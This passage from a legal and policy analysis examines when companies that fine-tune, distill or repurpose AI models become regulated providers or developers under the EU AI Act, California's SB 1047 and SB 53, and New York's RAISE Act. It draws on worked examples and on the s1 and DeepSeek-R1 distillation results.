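1. It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
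2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department starts using it to pick existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the vendor assessed none of this, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

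The vendor is then no longer the provider "of that specific AI system", though it presumably remains the provider of the unmodified copies it has sold to others. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider. The Act described this cooperation only in general terms until July 2026, when the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Where relevant, the vendor must now supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing.

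The first provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The maker of a general chatbot could use this exemption, but the recruitment vendor probably couldn't, because its system was high-risk from the start.

It is uncertain how clear the provider has to be, but the European Commission was strict on a related question in its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, published in May 2026. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a blanket ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if its documentation or marketing makes such uses feasible and foreseeable. The provider has to exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials. According to Mayer Brown, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and excludes nothing, the intended purpose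 includes the high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk before any customer uses or changes it.

Anyone who supplies a component of a high-risk system has a separate duty, with no such opt-out, to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of components. People who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

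Read literally, this requires the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model to make a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, even those it doesn't know about. That seems unworkable for a model with thousands of derivatives. CERRE also finds it unclear whether a provider that has ruled out high-risk uses of its system could still be required to help as a component supplier.

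### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a general chat model, which has 70 billion weights and was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 200,000 old loan files of about 1,000 tokens each. One pass through these files takes 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The bank then builds a program that reads a customer's application and produces a score from 0 to 100, which loan officers use in their decisions.

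The chat model's developer remains its provider. The bank used 1/75,000 of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold, so on the compute criterion it is not the provider of a new model. If fine-tuning has left the model able to do little except score loans, the result is probably not a general-purpose model, in which case no one has a general-purpose model provider's duties for it.

The bank is, however, the provider of the scoring system. Paul, Weiss lists credit scoring among the Annex III uses and warns that a business may become the provider of a high-risk system by fine-tuning a general-purpose model for one of them. If the bank started from the developer's chat product, it has changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and Article 25 makes it the provider. If it downloaded only the weights and built the rest itself, there was no earlier system to modify, but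 the bank is still a provider in the ordinary sense because it developed a system and put it into service under its own name. The bank is the provider in both cases even though it never sells the system.

The bank might argue that its officers make the decisions and the score is only preparation. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but under the draft guidelines the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Mayer Brown also reports that a specific recommendation or evaluation counts as decisive.

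The bank's status and duties as provider of the scoring system do not depend on compute. It would still be the provider if it had left the weights unchanged and written a long prompt telling the chat product how to score applications. CERRE reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a recruiting tool through an API using only a prompt template. If the bank had passed the one-third compute threshold, it would also have become the provider of a general-purpose model, but its duties for the scoring system would have been the same.

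A disadvantage of using instructions alone is that the chat company can replace the model behind its API, and the bank's scores may shift overnight. Under the guidelines on general-purpose models, the replacement may still count as the same model, but the bank's system has changed. CERRE lists a vendor's model swap as a doubtful case, and whether it is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the first assessment allowed for it.

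Under the rule's wording, the chat company could even count as a third party that has substantially modified the bank's system. It would be more sensible to expect the bank to require a fixed version by contract or plan for replacements, since it chose to build on a service that changes.

### Doubtful cases and missing guidelines

Several of CERRE's other cases involve no retraining. A company might use its recruitment system for every job it advertises, though the vendor assessed it only for entry-level ones. An HR department might use the vendor's settings page to change how the system weighs each criterion and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Both could change who gets a job, but it isn't clear that either is a substantial modification.

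The most awkward case arises when a hospital links systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another monitors patients on the ward after surgery and uses the risk estimate to set its alarms, with looser limits for low-risk patients. The first vendor updates its system as planned, using newer patient data, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the second vendor validated its alarms on the old estimates, so they may now work less well and leave patients less safe. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, and testing the updated system by itself would show only the improvement.

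CERRE wants the European Commission to address such cases with criteria, worked examples and lists of changes that do and do not qualify, much as EU guidance on medical-device software does. Where feasible, it would add performance thresholds, which would act like a capability trigger for systems. It also sorts changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation's oversight. Including safeguards would help with cases like Cedar, the model whose maker trained out its refusals. If a company did the same to a model inside a high-risk system, the change could count as a substantial modification even though the model had gained no ability.

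The other recommendations are for clearer rules on expanding a system's purpose, general-purpose systems and agents, testing with real users, cooperation between providers, and terms that differ between laws. CERRE notes, for instance, that a modifier seems to have no direct duty to tell the original provider about the change.

CERRE also wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, which would benefit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all among the members that supported the series or gave input. But it also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, which such companies might like less. CERRE is cautious about the check because of the extra work. Still, it is a good idea, and easier to carry out for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models because the first assessment gives the checker a fixed baseline.

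The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification and on Article 25, but its *Article 96* page lists no deadline for either. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. In late July, Paul, Weiss expected the guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25 in the second or third quarter of the year. The May draft guidelines on classification help decide whether a system is high-risk, but not whether a change to it is substantial.

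### The new dates

Companies have time to wait for the guidelines, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 25. For Annex III systems, such as the bank's, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 (the original date according to the law firm Cobalt) to 2 December 2027. For systems in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

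Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market or into service before the relevant date, it can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design after that date, in which case all the duties apply. A bank that starts using its scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years by leaving the design unchanged, which may discourage improvements.

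It is unclear whether quarterly retraining would end the exemption. "Significant change to the design" is a different phrase from "substantial modification". Also, a system that never went through a conformity assessment has no plan on file showing which changes its provider foresaw.

### Why the definition does not fit general-purpose models

The definition of substantial modification compares a changed system with the version that was assessed, but a general-purpose model has had no conformity assessment. The definition also covers changes that may affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, and those requirements don't apply to a model on its own. Nor does a general-purpose model have a single intended purpose. If its developer offers it for almost any use, a new use is hardly a change of purpose. If regulators instead treated each specialised use as a new purpose, many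 ordinary users would become providers.

CERRE shows that general-purpose systems already raise this problem. In one of its examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some begin to ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. The company never decided to build a recruitment tool, and it has no earlier assessment from which to tell when it acquired one. Agents, which plan and act by themselves, make this harder still, because they may enter a high-risk area during a broader task without anyone having chosen that purpose.

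A publisher of weights can therefore change a model a great deal without triggering this rule. The maker of Birch, the model specialized for hacking, has not altered a high-risk system or given any system a purpose listed in Annex III. If a company later built Birch into a program for screening job applicants, that program would be high-risk, and the company would be its provider, however little compute went into making Birch.

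## Derivative models in California and New York law

Congress had passed no general law on AI models when California and New York began to regulate the largest ones. The two states' bills treat derivatives very differently, and a hypothetical start-up illustrates the difference. It downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with 10²⁴ operations. If computing costs about $1 million per 10²⁴ operations, the other company paid $200 million and the start-up paid $1 million. The start-up would not be a provider under the EU's one-third criterion, because it used only 0.5% of the original compute.

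### SB 1047 and the covered model derivative

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in September 2024, but it dealt with derivatives more fully than the laws that followed. It applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

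These duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. A fine-tuner counted as a developer, and its model as a new covered model, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the fine-tuner had no duties under the bill and the original developer remained responsible.

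The start-up would have needed thirty times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That fixed number was 30% of the compute used to train the smallest covered model, which is close to the EU's one-third, but only 15% for the start-up's base model and 3% for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. Cheaper computing would have raised the threshold over time, because the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. At $1 million per 10²⁴ operations, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ costs $30 million, well above that minimum. At $250,000, it costs $7.5 million, and a fine-tuner could use up to 4 × 10²⁵ operations without becoming a developer.

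The bill also defined a "post-training modification" to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse", and the developer had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of such changes. The company behind Alder would therefore have had to plan for a version like Cedar, with its refusals trained out, before publishing Alder's weights. The company could not have used its licence to pass the liability to Cedar's maker, because the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability in exchange for access to a model.

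The definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake. It includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At $1 million per 10²⁴ operations, that covers runs between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations but not smaller ones, including the start-up's. A copy given $1 million of extra training in hacking would not have been a derivative, even though an unmodified copy would have been.

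The bill's literal exclusion of cheap fine-tunes from its definition of a derivative was surely unintended. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier version in which 3 × 10²⁵ operations alone made a fine-tuned model a covered model. The drafters added the $10 million condition later and seem to have copied it into the definition of a derivative as well. A court would probably have counted cheap fine-tunes as derivatives anyway, since the bill called for a liberal construction that served its purposes. Even on the literal text, the original developer had to assess how others might modify its covered model.

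### The open-source objection

In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI (a research group that publishes open models), and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill. They objected that developers would have to certify outcomes they could not responsibly certify. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They thought it especially unreasonable to make a developer identify tests that would show its model's derivatives are safe.

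Other critics feared that developers would release fewer open models. A letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats warned that this would happen if the original developer was liable for other people's misuse. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported opponents' fear that companies like Meta would close off their models, leaving small firms with nothing to build on. By this argument, the bill could harm a start-up even if it placed no duties on that start-up.

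Wiener had answered some of this in July in an open letter to two investment firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that the duty to be able to shut down a model did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. He also pointed out that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the model's size.

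A week after the open-source groups' letter, Wiener amended the bill. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, lists the changes. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the standard in much of tort law. They also made the $10 million threshold for fine-tuners permanent, so that no agency could lower it. A fine-tuner would count only its own compute, because an open-weight model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning. Calvin added that common-law standards would stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the threshold, though that would not help with unrelated companies that modified a model one after another.

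The amended bill also limited the original developer's liability to harms that its model caused or materially enabled. According to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if a malicious modifier could just as easily have made the dangerous model from scratch.

These changes answered much of the objection, since a developer no longer had to promise a result. But the limit on liability gives little protection to the developer of a very large model. The start-up's $1 million would buy 0.5% of the compute used to train its base model, so neither it nor most other modifiers could have built anything similar from scratch. If a derivative did harm with an ability it had inherited, the base model would probably have enabled that harm, and the case would depend on whether the base model's developer had taken reasonable care.

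A developer that knows an afternoon of training can remove a model's refusals could hardly rely on them as proof of care. It would need to show that the model was not dangerous without them. In effect, this requirement would have been a capability trigger for publishing weights. The critics were right that it could have stopped some open releases, but mainly those of models that were dangerous without their refusals, or that the developer had not tested well enough to know whether they were.

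### The governor's veto

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He argued that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he was right that it missed small models trained from scratch, however dangerous they were. It also missed student models trained on a covered model's outputs, because a student has its own weights and is not a copy. But he overlooked that the bill reached many specialised models made from a covered one, through the original developer's duties. He also offered no capability trigger to replace the compute threshold. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold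 of 10²⁶ operations.

### SB 53 and the company that fine-tunes lightly

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to draft a policy framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The law that followed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It mainly requires disclosure, and has no category for derivatives and no ban on releases that carry an unreasonable risk. In their findings, the legislators accepted Newsom's point about smaller models, but only as an issue that might need more legislation in future.

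SB 53 regulates the "frontier developer" of a "frontier model", a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, this count includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model that starts below the threshold can therefore pass it through later training.

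The start-up's model took 2.01 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so it is a frontier model. It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer. Read broadly, the definition covers the start-up, because it has trained a frontier model and the count for that model includes the original run, whoever paid for it. A narrow reading would exclude the start-up, because the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the start-up used 1% of that amount.

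The narrow reading is better. On the broad reading, the words about the person's own use add nothing, since anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically satisfy them. The California Legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Modifiers often don't know how much compute went into the base model. The EU gives them a substitute figure but SB 53 does not, which would be odd if every modifier needed to know the base model's compute.

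Lawyers do not treat it as settled whether these laws cover companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, advises such companies to check whether New York's law, whose definition is nearly identical to California's, covers them.

The narrow reading leaves a gap like the one in the EU rules. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model. But neither company has used 10²⁶ operations, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it.

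### What the revenue threshold changes

Which reading is right makes little difference to the start-up. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with a new frontier model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain whistleblowers.

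The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose annual gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, include risk assessments in its transparency reports and regularly summarize for the state the risks from its internal use of models. The civil penalties for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. On the broad reading, the start-up would therefore have to publish a web page and report incidents, but the attorney general could not fine it for failing to do so.

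The choice of reading matters much more to a big company outside the AI industry, because the revenue threshold counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. Suppose a supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales lightly fine-tunes the same open-weight model to answer customers' questions. On the broad reading, the chain becomes a large frontier developer and must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon. This result is another reason to prefer the narrow reading. If the chain bought the start-up, the start-up would pass the revenue threshold too.

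A frontier developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define the phrase. A large developer has to explain in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't follow that framework. The developer could choose a capability trigger, for instance by rerunning its tests after each update and publishing a report whenever a score rises by a set amount, or it could choose a vaguer standard. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so they need no written standard.

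The California Legislature did not limit this duty to a developer's own models. A laboratory that had already trained a frontier model would probably need to publish a report if it released a heavily modified version of a rival's model. On the narrow reading, the start-up could modify the same model just as heavily without incurring any duty, because it is not a frontier developer.

SB 53 gives the original developer only a weak responsibility for derivatives. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that deployment will materially contribute to a disaster. A careful assessment of an open-weight release would therefore consider what others could do by modifying the model. But the law would not stop the developer from publishing the weights if that assessment found alarming risks.

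### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislators tried to cover distilled models directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

The act's definition of distillation required the student to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but set no measure of similarity. The definition also covered only supervised learning. The act counted only the final training run as compute cost, so a company that spent a lot on generating the teacher's answers but little on training the student on them could stay under $5 million.

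The act limited the clause's reach by imposing duties only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. An outside company that made only distilled models would have needed about twenty of them, at just over $5 million each, to qualify. The clause mainly affected large laboratories that distilled their own big models into smaller, cheaper ones, which then also needed safety protocols.

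The start-up would have had no duties under the act as passed. It fine-tuned a model instead of distilling one, its final training run cost $1 million, and the act had no clause that added the base model's compute to a modifier's. If it had distilled the model for the same amount, it would still have been under the $5 million threshold.

The company that trained the base model would have been a large developer, and its protocol would have had to describe how it tested whether others could increase the risk of critical harm by modifying the model or using it to create another frontier model. But the New York State Senate's bill protected developers more than SB 1047 did. If another person inflicted the harm, the bill would attribute it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of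 those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

New York has removed the distillation clause from its act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism fits the distillation clause, though the amendment mostly brings New York into line with California, which has no such clause. The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) repeals and replaces the whole article, and Cooley confirms that the new definition no longer covers distillation.

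Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so New York law may have formally covered distilled models for the eight days in between.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's cumulative compute count, definition of a frontier developer and $500 million revenue threshold, so the start-up's position is the same in both states. The teacher's compute almost certainly does not count towards a student model's total, because the count covers the student's own training and that of any model it started from. A small student can therefore match a frontier model and remain outside both laws.

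New York's version differs in a few ways that could affect people who modify models. Frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines on large ones rise to $3 million for repeat violations. New York universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI models, so a university laboratory could fine-tune a frontier model for such research without having to determine whether it had become a developer. The New York State Senate also preserved a large developer's right to argue that someone else, possibly the person who modified its model, was responsible for a harm.

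### Pending reviews and federal preemption

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Under the broad reading, both are hard when the base model's compute is secret, so the department has good reason to address light fine-tuning. But it can only make recommendations to the legislature. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services has more power, since it can adopt binding rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028, it must also report each year on any changes it recommends to the law.

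Federal law could preempt these state rules. The law firm Alston & Bird expected the Trump administration to challenge the states' AI laws to prevent a patchwork of rules. At the end of March 2026, Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress to override them, and advised companies to keep complying until Congress or the courts acted. SB 53 already gives way to any federal law that preempts it. If Congress adopted a definition of a frontier model without overriding the states, California's department would have to align its recommendations with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allowed.

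An override would change little for the start-up, which has almost no obligations under either law. It would matter more to the large companies that train base models, because they would no longer have to publish how they assess the risks of releasing those models.

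## s1 and the DeepSeek-R1 distillations: large gains from little compute

A compute trigger suits modified models only if modifications that use little compute change a model little. In January 2025, two teams published strong evidence against this. Both used distillation with a reasoning model as the teacher. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and often check it along the way.

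### 800,000 samples from R1

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek made the reasoning model R1 from its own V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then generated about 800,000 samples with R1, about half of them maths and a quarter code, and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them. Four were Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and two were Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on these six models, though it thought this could have improved them a good deal.

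One of the tests was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answer without a long reasoning stage, solved 9.3% and 16% of them. The 32-billion-weight student solved 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%, and even the smallest student solved 28.9%.

DeepSeek also tried to improve the 32-billion-weight Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That version solved only 47% of the AIME problems. DeepSeek concluded that small models need "enormous computational power" to learn this way and may still do worse than distilled ones. If regulators ranked the reinforcement-learning and distilled versions by the compute used to modify them, they would probably rank the weaker one higher.

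### 1,000 samples from Gemini

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, wanted the simplest recipe that would produce a strong reasoning model. The team, mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write out its reasoning and answer for each. The researchers then removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they drew questions across 50 fields, favouring those with long reasoning, until they had 1,000. (They had admitted 384 of the 1,000 directly from datasets they trusted.)

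They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set in 26 minutes, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The table gives the percentage of correct answers they report for their model, s1, and for others. MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, on which experts with a PhD in the relevant field score about 70%.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
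| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, after training | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with forced longer reasoning | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1's 32-billion-weight student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

For the third row, the team used a technique it calls budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software inserts the word "Wait" instead of the end marker. The model then continues reasoning, often by checking its work. The technique doesn't change the model's weights or use any training compute.

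Most of s1's gain came from training. On AIME, training added seven correct answers out of 30, and forcing the model to reason longer added two. On GPQA, s1 gained 15 correct answers out of 198 from training and six from longer reasoning. On MATH-500, it gained 43 out of 500 from training and two from longer reasoning.

The two sources of gain partly overlap, because training on long worked answers also makes a model write longer ones. On a set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per answer on average and R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning. A version of s1 wrote about 7,000 tokens per AIME problem. Much of the extra computation therefore happens when the model is used, but the one-third rule counts only training. Longer answers don't explain the whole gain, though. The original Qwen model still did worse than s1 when the s1 team had it answer each question up to 64 times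 and took the most common answer.

Some of these scores are imprecise, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The third row also combines scores from different settings. With four forced continuations, s1 reached 56.7% on AIME but only 92.2% on MATH-500, slightly below its MATH-500 score without forcing. On AIME 2025, a newer set of problems, s1 solved 26.7% without forcing and at most 36.7% with it.

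The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's paper but 58.3% in the appendix to the s1 paper. If a law set a capability trigger at a gain of ten points, that discrepancy alone could decide whether a model met it.

### The share of the original compute

The European Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate the compute for the s1 run. The first uses the hardware, and the annex gives the H100 a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second:

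16 chips × 1,560 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is an upper limit, since it assumes that the chips ran at full speed throughout. The second uses the amount of text. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the team went through them five times:

6 × 32 billion weights × 23.5 million tokens ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The base model's compute is less certain. Muennighoff and colleagues say only that pre-training spans trillions of tokens. If Qwen2.5-32B saw 18 trillion, the figure in the Commission's annex for an unnamed model with 1.5 billion weights, its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The s1 run then used at most 1/140,000 of that compute, and the team could have repeated it more than 46,000 times before passing one-third of it. Even if the base model saw only one trillion tokens, the s1 run would have used about 1/7,800 of its pre-training compute. The Commission's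 fallback threshold for a modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,350 times what the s1 run used.

DeepSeek used more compute than s1, but still very little. Its samples average 5,355 tokens, so one pass through all of them is about 4.3 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-weight student, one pass takes 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.024% of the compute assumed for the original model, and ten passes would take 0.24%. Only the fixed threshold in the EU AI Office's April 2025 draft, about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, might have covered one of these students. The 70-billion-weight Llama student would have exceeded it with two passes, at 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

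### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) survey cheap improvements to AI models and measure them by their compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an improvement, and a model of the same family would need training compute C′ to reach that score without it. The gain is C′ ÷ C.

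Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other researchers' published results, from which they could often calculate only a minimum gain. For example, one team had fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and maths, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much training compute. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

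The survey's closest case to s1 is Orca, a model with 13 billion weights fine-tuned on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although ChatGPT took about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from fine-tuning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used about 2.5% of Orca's original training compute. The s1 run used less than 0.001% of its base model's, by the estimate above.

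By this measure, the one-third threshold looks very high. Spending a third of the original compute on further ordinary training gives, by definition, a gain of about 1.33. Most of the gains in the survey were several times larger, at least on tests that suited the methods.

s1 also shows a weakness in the measure. To find C′, someone would have to find or train a larger Qwen model that reaches s1's scores without learning to reason at length. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights is generally no better at maths than the one with 32 billion. V3-Base is far larger than either, yet it solved only 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems before its reinforcement learning. Perhaps no realistic amount of ordinary pre-training would have matched s1, in which case the measure can't give its gain a useful value. Davidson and colleagues had a similar problem when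 they extrapolated from other models. They doubted one of their estimates, 1,200,000, and put little weight on any single figure.

### Narrow gains and ability already in the base model

A gain of 10 on one test is worth less than ten times the pre-training compute, because more pre-training usually helps with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues make this point too. In one of their examples, fine-tuning on scientific papers produced a gain of about 1,700 on a hard maths test but only 5 on an easier one.

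Both experiments of January 2025 produced models that were stronger in maths than in other subjects. The smallest model distilled from R1 beat GPT-4o on both maths tests, but scored 33.8% on GPQA against GPT-4o's 49.9%, and did about half as well as GPT-4o on a coding test. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 beat o1-preview at maths but trailed it by 14 points in science.

The gains from longer reasoning may be narrow in the same way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on 14 reasoning models, including models distilled from R1 that were made to continue reasoning up to twelve times. The conclusion is plausible, since a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. It also suggests that low-compute reasoning training adds less to a model's danger when the obstacle is specialist knowledge than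 when it is solving a long problem.

A deeper objection is that the training may have added little ability. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already been exposed to a lot of reasoning in pre-training and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". Two of their results are good evidence for this. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions to be correct, so the examples are unlikely to have worked mainly by teaching the model mathematics. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and raised the AIME score only from 50% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem. The choice of examples did matter, since training on 1,000 random ones from the same pool gave 36.7%. DeepSeek likewise concluded that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

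If this is right, it is hard to say whether s1 meets the general test in the EU guidelines, which is a significant change in capabilities. The change is large compared with Qwen as released, but there is no change if Qwen's capabilities include whatever anyone can draw out of it with half an hour of training.

The second comparison is better for deciding whether to publish a base model's weights, because somebody will do that half hour of training. The first is better for deciding a modifier's obligations to the public, because people who would never have trained Qwen can download s1.

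Limits on answer length can also distort the comparison. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on three small open models, with answer limits so short that the models often ran out of room on AIME problems before training. It reports that this training makes a model more accurate within the limit but reduces how much it gains from longer answers. A tester who used only the short limit could therefore measure a large improvement, part of which would disappear if the original and trained models both had room to finish.

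### The teacher's compute

None of the sums above includes the compute that went into the teachers. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base, from which it made R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only 37 billion of the model's weights are active for any one token, so the usual formula gives roughly:

6 × 37 billion active weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Commission's annex lets a developer leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If DeepSeek had to count that compute as part of its modification of Qwen, the modification would have used about 95% of the base model's estimated compute, well over the one-third threshold.

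By contrast, the maker of a systemic-risk model has to count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless those answers are public. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, so R1 needed about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write 4.3 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the teacher's pre-training compute. Even if DeepSeek threw away nine answers for every one it kept, the total would be only a thousandth. The developer of an ordinary model, such as the Qwen student, counts neither amount.

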